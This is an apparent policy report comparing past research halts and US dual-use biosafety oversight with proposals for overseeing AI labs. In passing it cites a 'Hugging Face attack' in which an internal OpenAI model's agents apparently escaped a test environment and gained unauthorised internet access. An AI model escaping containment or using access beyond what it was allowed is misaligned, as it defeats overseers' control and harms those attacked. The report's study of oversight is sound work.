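Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his group before publication. The reviewers circulated each paper by post, let the harmless ones through and withheld the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had earlier suggested paying young physicists who gave up a publication, since they had not yet established their reputations.

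Within a few weeks, Breit's group controlled what American journals published on fission. This worked partly because people were now much more afraid. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit also had an easier task than Szilard because he needed only a few editors to cooperate, while Szilard had needed every group to trust every other.

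Withholding research from publication can itself reveal that the research is happening. Soviet physicists noticed that prominent American names had disappeared from the journals and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

### Did secrecy mislead the German programme?

The best-known argument that this secrecy mattered concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940, Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi thought it absurd to withhold the result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. German scientists later concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the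 Second World War.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) draws on the German reports to dispute the usual explanation that Germany gave up on graphite because the physicist Walther Bothe botched an experiment in January 1941. One of Bothe's colleagues had calculated that a reactor could work only if carbon's absorption of neutrons was no more than 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for the best German graphite and estimated 7.5, give or take 1, for the carbon in it. When Park and colleagues corrected his graphite figure with modern data, it fell only to 7.7. Pure carbon absorbs about 3.2, so most of the absorption Bothe measured came from the combination of carbon and impurities in graphite that was poorly suited to a reactor.

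Much of the excess came from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. By February 1942, the army's reviewers knew about the boron but still rejected carbon, because they believed nobody could make it much purer. Germany was also short of coke, the raw material for graphite, and needed it for steel. The Americans found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and put their graphite order ahead of all other war production.

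Fermi withheld a figure of 3.0 millibarns, which the German physicist Werner Heisenberg had already predicted from theory. Publication might have made Bothe suspect his sample sooner, but it would not have given Germany purer coke. Park and colleagues were explaining the German decision and did not test the effect of publication, but their evidence makes Weart's suggestion look much less likely.

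### Recombinant DNA

Biologists began their best-known moratorium when very few people had the necessary technique. In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

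By 1973, other scientists had developed a simpler way of making recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Researchers at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy asked Berg for help. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

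The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the new technique, so some of the people with the most to gain from it asked for the halt. Nobody had legal power to enforce the halt, but no open breach became known. The halt covered the most worrying experiments, so the rest of the field could continue.

In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should follow the moratorium. The letter had proposed the moratorium seven months earlier, although *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) attributes the proposal to the conference. The conference largely replaced the moratorium with precautions, which were stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous. Riskier work would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely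 to survive outside them. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, would still have to wait.

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now argued against restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, worried that recommendations would become law. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that the scientists it funded had to follow. It began relaxing them in 1978, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

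### Was Asilomar too narrow?

The organisers confined the conference mainly to laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Critics have argued that this turned a question about what society should allow into a question about how to handle bacteria safely. Berg later replied that the meeting had little time and that many of the other applications were still speculative. The narrow agenda probably also helped the scientists agree. They could match laboratory precautions to a rough estimate of danger, but they had no comparable way to settle whether parents should be allowed to alter their children's genes.

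This defence works less well for weapons. While Western biologists were debating accidents, the Soviet Union was building Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that would employ tens of thousands of people and use genetic engineering. No laboratory rule agreed in California could have stopped it. But leaving weapons off the agenda made it easier to treat the problem as one that careful scientists could solve by themselves.

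Others objected to who made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium and scientists alone had lifted it, although they were making public policy. Most voters at Asilomar worked in fields that stood to benefit from the new technique. Defenders of the scientists reply that nobody else understood the experiments well enough to identify the dangers, that the scientists restricted themselves before anyone made them, and that journalists reported on the debate from the meeting. The public also had a say afterwards, when NIH held a hearing on its draft guidelines. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel allowed the work to go ahead with extra precautions.

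The later safety record supports the scientists' technical judgement and, if anything, suggests they were too cautious. Watson came to think the whole exercise had been an overreaction. The record does not weaken Kennedy's complaint, which would have been just as fair if the scientists had been right about everything.

Berg doubted that others could easily repeat what his colleagues had done. In 2008, he pointed out that most of the scientists involved had worked at public institutions. He thought researchers should involve the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Company scientists at the leading AI labs already do much of the most advanced AI research.

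### Pausing the bird flu experiments

Unlike Berg, who put off his experiment, the bird flu researchers had finished theirs before the argument began. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as humans. They argued that knowing which mutations to look for would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Critics thought this benefit did not justify creating a virus that might cause a pandemic.

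In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to print the results without the details needed to repeat them. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on this kind of experiment. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments review the rules. In the end, the pause lasted about a year.

The board changed its advice in March after reading revised versions of the papers, and both were published in full by the end of June. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that the publication restrictions had lasted only a few months. The researchers continued to hold back new experiments for the rest of the pause.

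In January 2013, the researchers ended the pause in countries that had settled their safety rules. Those with American funding had to wait a little longer for the US government to publish its own. Nobody had yet shown that the experiments were safe. As at Asilomar, the researchers who had paused the work also decided when to resume it.

The next halt came from the US government, which funded the research. In the summer of 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revealed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading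 through the air between mammals. The government asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily, though NIH soon exempted several projects.

The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a framework for reviewing such research. Officials later cleared both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups to resume. Unlike the voluntary pause, the funding pause did not require the researchers to agree, but it did not bind laboratories with private or foreign funding.

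The dispute has since moved from pausing the work to ending public support for it. In July 2026, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. It says that in some clear cases the possible benefits do not outweigh the risks. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If they are right, holding back research can reduce safety as well as slow science.

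### The edited babies

Scientists call changing an embryo's genes germline editing because the changes can pass to later generations. A technique called CRISPR made such changes much easier, and in April 2015 a Chinese team reported that it had used CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Some researchers had already called for a halt even to laboratory work on germline editing. Others wanted to continue studying embryos but not to start pregnancies with them.

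The second view prevailed in December 2015, when scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to use germline editing to create a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They did not call their statement a moratorium, and they set no date or procedure for deciding when these conditions had been met. In 2017, the US National Academies suggested in a report that clinical trials might be acceptable under strict conditions.

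In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on with a standard method, so the girls gained little from a risky procedure. He Jiankui presented his work as consistent with the 2017 report, but other scientists condemned the experiment.

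Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some later said they had urged him to stop. None alerted the public, and they had no obvious place to report him because the 2015 statement had not created one. Through informal peer review, scientists had therefore found the problem before the twins were born, but they could only object.

In March 2019, prominent researchers, including two inventors of CRISPR editing, called for a moratorium under which countries would agree not to allow pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period. Others preferred strict regulation. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison that December, by which time a third gene-edited child had been born. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. No further births have come to light, but in 2025 private investors in the United States began backing companies interested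 in embryo editing.

### Mirror life

Mirror life researchers have tried to stop much earlier than the bird flu or germline scientists did. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and life almost always uses just one of them. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, so they might barely respond to it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, but scientists fear that a sufficiently robust one might still thrive outside the laboratory.

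A 1992 letter in *Science* warned that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, and urged anyone hoping to create it to think this through before starting, according to Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*. The research went ahead anyway, and the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019, BBC Science Focus reports.

In December 2024, a group of scientists published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report on the dangers of mirror organisms. AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, reports that they asked researchers to pause the work and funders to commit to not supporting it. They set no date for resuming, whereas the bird flu researchers had at first planned to stop for only 60 days. Common Dreams quotes the mirror-organism group's view that nobody should create such organisms "unless compelling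 evidence emerges" that these would not pose extraordinary dangers. This position, which they extended to organisms with built-in safeguards, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to start.

Some of the scientists giving the warning had previously wanted to build mirror life. The Straits Times says their own analysis changed their minds. They had little to lose by stopping, since they thought the goal was at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it is ten to 30 years away. The scientists' proposal leaves room for research on mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

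Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation as one of them. The 2024 authors do not believe anyone is now trying to build mirror bacteria. According to AMR.Solutions' *The threat of mirror bacteria* (2025), scientists have also set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which spent 2025 working towards a global agreement that such research should not proceed.

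Governments have begun to respond. Under the US policy of July 2026, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous work that the government will not fund. The newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) reports that the British government has committed to working on the risks. It also describes a joint statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that nobody should ever create mirror organisms.

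The American policy acknowledges that stopping dangerous research by all US organisations, including privately funded ones, would require new legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* confirms that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from rules on particular pathogens and toxins. The policy also exempts purely computational work unless it involves certain foreign organisations, so a group could design parts of a mirror organism on a computer without breaching the funding ban.

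Researchers also disagree about where to stop. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned in late 2025 that other kinds of biology might inadvertently make mirror life easier to create. A ban that began only with the final assembly of a living cell would allow most of the work leading up to it, while one that began much earlier could block useful drugs. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life (2025)* describes a meeting of more than 125 people that took a more permissive approach. Participants discussed how safety rules and public debate could develop alongside the science, rather than whether the work should ever happen. That approach allows more research, but it risks delaying the decision to stop until some group has almost finished.

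### Why some halts lasted

The cases differ in ways that affect whether a halt can last. The entries below are rough judgements, especially those on cost and detection.

| Case | Groups able to do the work | Cost of waiting | Ease of detecting a breach | Control of funds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | A few leading groups | High: priority, funding and fear of Germany | Easy for publications, hard for experiments | No common funder | Failed in 1939; American journals complied from mid-1940 |
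| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Few at first, rising quickly | Moderate: months of delay in a promising field | Hard inside laboratories, easier once results appeared | Mostly public, with NIH dominant in America | No known open breach; safety rules replaced the halt |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | A small group of specialists | Moderate: delayed work on pandemic flu | Fairly easy among known laboratories | Mostly public | Held for about a year, but the original papers came out |
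| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Specialist virus laboratories | Disputed: possible loss of pandemic preparation | Easy for federal grants, harder elsewhere | Strong for federal money, none for private money | Lasted three years, with exemptions |
| Germline editing, 2015–18 | Many groups with CRISPR and fertility expertise | Low for most patients, high for someone seeking to be first | Hard, because pregnancies are private | Weak and divided | Breached within three years |
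| Mirror life, since 2024 | None yet | Low for now | Uncertain, especially for early steps | Public and charitable funders have influence; private money is a gap | No known breach, but nobody can yet build it |

Holding back research is easier when few groups can do it, but that was not enough in 1939. Joliot-Curie's laboratory was one of very few that could do the experiment, and its refusal ended the plan. The American committee of 1940 and the funding pause of 2014 lasted longer because someone controlled a resource the researchers needed. Breit had influence over publication through the cooperation of journal editors, and the White House controlled funding.

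The leading AI labs resemble the fission groups of 1939 in some respects. There are few of them, each expects the others to continue, and each hopes to profit from what it discovers. They also raise much of their own money, so a public funder could not halt their work the way the White House halted flu research. A lab can test a new model for months before anyone outside learns that it exists. But if training a very capable model requires unusually large amounts of computing power, a reviewer may find the training easier to monitor than a CRISPR experiment in a clinic.

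Timing matters as much as control. The mirror life researchers acted before anyone could build the organism, so stopping meant giving up an ambition rather than a nearly finished project. The bird flu researchers stopped after they had produced the viruses. An AI lab that waits for a dangerous result before pausing will usually be in a similar position to the bird flu researchers, because it will already have a model to protect and rivals who may soon build something similar.

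### The missing cases

These examples cannot show how often scientists hold back, because restraint leaves little evidence. A researcher who thinks of a dangerous experiment and decides against it has no results to publish, and describing the idea might encourage somebody else to try it. People know about Berg's decision in 1971 largely because he later led a famous public campaign. The mirror life researchers also chose to explain why they had changed their minds. Others may have abandoned similar work without telling anyone.

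Secret breaches are also missing from the record, so a moratorium with no known violations may still have been broken. He Jiankui wanted recognition, so he was likely to reveal what he had done. Biopreparat's scientists, however, had orders to conceal their work, and the Soviet Union kept the programme going for about two decades after signing the treaty that banned biological weapons.

It is also hard to tell what a halt prevented. Recombinant DNA turned out to be less dangerous than many scientists feared, but those who called for a halt in 1974 could not have known that. The absence of a pandemic after the bird flu experiments does not show that they were safe, because an experiment with a small chance of causing a catastrophe will usually end without one.

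Better reporting could fill some of these gaps. The July 2026 policy requires American institutions that receive federal money for life sciences to report dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that they carry out with other funding. Scientists who drop an idea before proposing it will still have nothing to report.

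## How does dual-use research oversight work, and would it fit AI?

Dual-use research is intended to be beneficial, but its results could also do serious harm. For example, a study of how a virus becomes resistant to a drug may help doctors, but it may also produce a virus they cannot treat. In the United States, scientists who want federal funding for such work must submit it for several reviews before they start. Some researchers want similar rules for AI.

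### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants to test whether a new drug keeps working against bird flu when the virus is exposed to it for several weeks. A resistant virus could appear, although she isn't trying to create one.

A virologist seeking federal funding must be the first to assess her own proposal. The U.S. Government's policy of July 2026 lists seven dangerous outcomes, including drug resistance, easier spread and the return of an extinct pathogen. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes if the result could also have serious consequences for society. If the research only might produce one of these outcomes, agencies can fund it after further review. The virologist must state in writing which description fits her proposal.

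That can be hard to decide. An outcome counts as possible if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy gives no figure for a substantial risk. Suppose she decides that resistance is possible but unlikely enough for her to apply. A committee at her university then goes through the risks and benefits with her. It needs at least five members who understand the science and have no conflict of interest. Another university official certifies that the application is accurate.

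If the funding agency is interested, she and the committee write a fuller assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiment so that it doesn't become banned research. Running the original experiment in a more secure laboratory would not be enough. She might instead test the drug on an isolated viral protein, which would tell her less about resistance but could not create a resistant virus.

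The agency sends the plan to a single government-wide review body, whose members should include microbiologists, doctors and specialists in law enforcement. The body should reply within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or when national security is at stake. It only makes a recommendation, and the agency decides.

Once the work begins, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If the work starts to look like banned research, she must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise or report the problem, she and the university could lose their current grants and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that institutions could also face claims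 under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who obtain government money dishonestly.

The later steps depend heavily on the lead scientist's first answer. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the decision to make the lead scientist responsible, because that person knows the work. But the scientist also has a reason to play down the danger, since admitting it brings months of review and perhaps a refusal. Agencies therefore have to look for risky proposals that scientists have declared harmless, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of those declarations each year.

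Much of this system had not started by late 2026. The policy gave the government until mid-October to create the review body and agencies until mid-November to issue guidance, although another passage gives agencies until January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already flagged would stay paused until NIH's own requirements were ready.

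### From lists to outcomes

The earliest of these rules relied on lists. In 2012, the government told funding agencies to look for projects that used any of 15 agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus and anthrax, in any of seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy gave research institutions a similar job. A project had to match both lists, so work on an unlisted virus could escape review even if it made the virus much more dangerous.

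A framework introduced in 2017 based oversight on the expected result of the research instead. It covered work likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. This reduced the problem of viruses escaping review because they weren't on a list, but left more room for argument about what counted as an enhancement.

One such argument concerned an NIH-funded experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) recounts that researchers put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus, and that the altered virus could infect human cells. The two sides agreed on what the researchers had done but disagreed about whether the oversight rules covered it. Critics thought the 2014 funding pause should have applied to the project and that officials should later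 have reviewed it under the 2017 framework. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the framework applied.

COGR, an association of research institutions, explains that the government combined the earlier policies into one in 2024. The new policy covered two categories of research: dual-use work on a longer list of agents, and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days.

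NIH then ended its support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended its support for such research elsewhere, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. The replacement policy came out more than ten months late. Before then, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the older rules still applied.

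The U.S. Government confirms that the July 2026 policy has replaced the 2024 one. The new policy covers any biological agent and bans funding for the most dangerous research instead of only requiring review. Officials call it a single, clear standard, but scientists disagree about how clear it is.

### What have the rules stopped?

It is hard to tell how much dangerous research the rules have prevented. During the 2014 pause, part of NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work it thought the pause covered. The Congressional Research Service could not determine for certain which of the 36 projects first identified had stopped. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, was the only agency to set up a review process under the 2017 framework. The new review body will have to report publicly each year on its recommendations, which should make its work easier for outsiders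 to judge.

The latest pause shows that a broad rule can stop research whose danger is disputed. NIH and other funders paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubt that these projects belong with the most dangerous research. The pause also covered some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

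In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says the new policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict in practice. He has long argued for tighter controls on risky pathogen research, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as a defence of scientists' freedom.

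Wain-Hobson sees the broad wording as a strength, since no list could anticipate every dangerous experiment. If reviewers worked quickly, a harmless project caught by mistake might lose only a few weeks. But scientists whose projects NIH paused in 2025 were still waiting more than a year later, because the government had not finished setting up the review that could clear them.

Universities also have biosafety committees, which grew out of the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA. These committees review genetic experiments and often other hazardous work. Outsiders have had little chance to see how well they do this. NIH has expected institutions to publish committee meeting minutes only since June 2025, according to Harvard Medical School. A draft policy from NIH (2026) would also make the committees responsible for naturally occurring pathogens and other biological hazards, and change which accidents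 they must report.

Better accident records would also help the people reviewing new experiments. The Congressional Research Service reports that no single database collects all laboratory incidents, so it is hard to estimate how often an altered virus might escape. Some researchers therefore doubt that weighing risks against benefits is reliable. Others reply that people in many fields have to make such judgements with incomplete data.

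Private research is another gap. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, estimated in 2023 that the private sector carried out about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. The new policy requires institutions to report such work only if they also take federal money for life sciences. If a company takes none, the government can only encourage it to set up similar reviews and warn that refusing may affect its chances of funding later.

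### Dangerous agents and general-purpose models

The biological rules could begin with a list because pathogens have names and reasonably well-known properties. An AI model is harder to classify because the same model might help a student with an essay, repair a program and explain how to grow a virus. A list of dangerous models would soon be out of date, and a ban on helping with dangerous subjects would block a lot of ordinary work in biology and computer security.

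Rules based on outcomes fit AI better, and labs' safety frameworks already tie safeguards to what a model can do. Virologists can often predict the possible results of an experiment from what is known about the virus, but AI developers have less information to predict from before they train a model. Reviewers would therefore have to test the model as well as read the proposal.

Different tests can also suggest different levels of danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) compares several studies of how much AI helps people with biological work. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those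 with only the internet. A model could therefore look dangerous in a written test and still give a beginner little practical help.

The result also depends on what the reviewer tests. Chan and colleagues point out that software that lets a model plan and use other programs can make it much more capable than the model alone. A reviewer who tested only the model might miss what a customer could later do with it by adding such software.

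Lists may still be useful for specialised tools. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, tried to make it safer by leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. But their list could not stop other researchers from later training the model on 110 of those viruses. The altered model had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that could evade the immune system.

### Public grants and private money

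A five-year ban on federal research funding is a serious threat to a virologist, who will probably need another grant, but it would hardly affect the leading AI labs, which raise much of their own money. To have similar leverage over the labs, the government would need either a law that applied regardless of how they were funded or contracts that they wanted to keep.

Under the biological policy, one federal life-sciences grant is enough to make a university assess all its life-sciences research, including work the grant doesn't fund. A government that bought an AI lab's services could similarly require the lab to review every large training run, including runs for models it never planned to sell. That would cover internal models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. But a lab that disliked the condition could give up the contract and continue training models without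 the reviews.

Even in biology, the government has chosen not to restrict most computer work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in the field instead of banning funding for research that uses it. The policy applies once a scientist proposes to make a dangerous organism designed with AI. This leaves room for useful research, but it assumes that someone will notice when a scientist is about to turn a design into a physical sample.

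### Physical samples and copied software

A laboratory keeps its pathogens in a particular building, where officials can inspect the freezers and check who has access. In 2023, the federal programme for especially dangerous agents and toxins had 226 organisations and 8,599 people registered. These controls can fail, and a virus that escapes can keep replicating. But anyone stealing or recreating a pathogen still needs materials and practical skill.

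A model is easy to copy once someone has the files, so if a developer publishes them, nobody can reliably get every copy back. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis of 57 advanced AI tools for biology, which found that about six in ten of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. A rule that took effect only at publication would come too late for these tools.

Containment is more realistic before release, while the files are on a lab's own computers. The lab has to protect them from thieves and insiders. The Hugging Face attack showed that it also has to stop a model's agents from escaping the test environment. This work is closer to computer security than to laboratory safety, and biosafety specialists would have little advantage in checking it.

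For biological risks, there is another chance to intervene when someone turns a design into DNA. Most scientists order DNA from suppliers, which can refuse suspicious requests. From July 2027, scientists with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Chan and colleagues warn that screening has often relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences. An AI system could design a sequence that functions like a dangerous one but looks different enough to pass.

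This approach would do nothing about a model that attacks computers, because the attacker would not need to order anything from a laboratory supplier. Rules based on pathogens are therefore more useful for AI used in biology than for AI in general.

### Adapting the research categories

Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to apply dual-use rules to generative AI, which includes the models behind chatbots. They start from seven categories that an American biosecurity board used to identify dual-use research, and suggest an AI equivalent for each. Four of the seven show how they make the translation:

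| Biological research that… | Equivalent concern in AI |
|---|---|
| makes an agent more harmful | More persuasive disinformation, deepfakes or better cyberattacks |
| weakens immunity or vaccines | AI output that outpaces defences such as watermarks and fact-checking software |
| helps an agent resist treatment or escape detection | Behaviour that people cannot predict or detect |
| helps an agent survive or spread | Code or text that disguises malicious activity |

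One objection to applying this oversight to AI is that pathogens exist in nature, while people make AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis fairly reply that the altered bird flu viruses did not exist in nature either, and that scientists created a new risk by making them. A more practical problem is that almost any general improvement in a language model will make it better at writing persuasive text and computer code. If the categories treat those abilities as enough to trigger a review, most capabilities work will need one.

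Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest that a technology should count as dual-use only if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, which would exclude a kitchen knife even though it can hurt someone. They think research on powerful generative AI in general meets this standard. A reviewer would still have to decide which projects could continue, and the translated categories give little help with that.

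They also see a symbolic benefit, because calling AI research dual-use could make politicians take its effects on society more seriously. They don't expect research to stop. A builder worried that capabilities are moving too fast would probably want more than greater awareness.

Chan and colleagues propose linking specific levels of capability to specific duties. Reviewers could then treat a tool that predicts the shape of a protein differently from one that could help make a virus more transmissible. The duties would fall on several groups, so that one failure would not remove all the protection. Agreeing on the levels is difficult, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that developers and policymakers do not yet have clear, consistent boundaries.

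### Reporting dangerous capabilities

Governments could also require labs to report dangerous capabilities when they find them. For example, if a model were unusually good at breaking into hospital computers, the lab would tell a government office, which could help hospitals prepare. In 2023, a US executive order created a limited reporting duty by requiring developers of the largest models to share information about their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

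A lab can report only the dangerous capabilities it finds, so a duty to report them could discourage careful testing. One partial remedy is to copy the biological policy's audits of proposals that scientists have declared harmless. An independent reviewer could retest some of the models in which a lab had found nothing dangerous. The reviewer would need enough access to test them properly, and would have to keep the results from attackers and competing labs.

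Reporting also gives other people a chance to prepare, and the work doesn't necessarily have to stop. The biological policy, however, requires scientists to halt when they think they may have crossed its threshold, and then report it within 24 hours. If a similar rule had covered unauthorised internet access, OpenAI's staff would have had to stop when they saw the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack. They would still have had to recognise what the warnings meant, as a virologist must when her experiment goes wrong.

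## Have ethics and publication reviews changed AI research?

A university biologist who wants federal money for a risky experiment must have it reviewed first, but most AI researchers have never faced a similar requirement. American universities have institutional review boards, which approve research on people, but under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of the knowledge gained. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language research, reports that machine-learning projects usually go to such a board only if they involve human subjects or people who label data. Reviewers rarely look at the effects on wider society.

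To try to fill this gap, Stanford University reviews some AI projects before it releases grant money, and the main AI conferences review finished papers. Some Stanford researchers say the early review changed their projects. Conference review has changed what authors write more often than the research they do. Neither kind of review focuses on whether a project would make AI more capable before anyone could control it.

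### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they tied it to funding because money gave them rare leverage. Most AI research at the university went ahead without a review board's approval, but researchers often sought grants.

Anyone applying for a grant from Stanford's main AI institute includes a statement, a page or longer, on the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and on how the design will reduce them. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund and sends them to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and sociology. At least two panelists read each proposal. The panel can approve it or ask the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. The institute releases the money only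 after this process, but it makes the final decision and could fund a project against the panel's advice.

One team wanted to build a system to detect stress at work. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers or governments could use it for surveillance, but offered only a general promise to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team explained how it would protect the data, but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. The researchers eventually promised to describe the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted. This might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from buying a version without the protections.

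The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 smaller ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

### What the Stanford researchers changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 smaller projects and received replies from 23 of the projects. Of those who replied, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for this figure, so the sample is too small to show whether most researchers were influenced. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, but among those the panel had approved without asking for a response, 37 per cent would do so only if they had to.

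Of 16 researchers interviewed, four named something concrete they had changed, and two of those described significant changes. One of the two, an engineer studying well-being in buildings, was rethinking the project around privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to affect their work. Five thought it had changed nothing. The last said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected, so the review came too late even though it took place before funding.

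These are the researchers' own accounts. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't measure attitudes beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The study is reasonable evidence that some projects changed, but it cannot show how much safer they became.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over 67 million dollars, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that first adopted it. The organisers say they inform the funder when a project's benefits don't seem to outweigh its risks, but they don't say how often this has happened.

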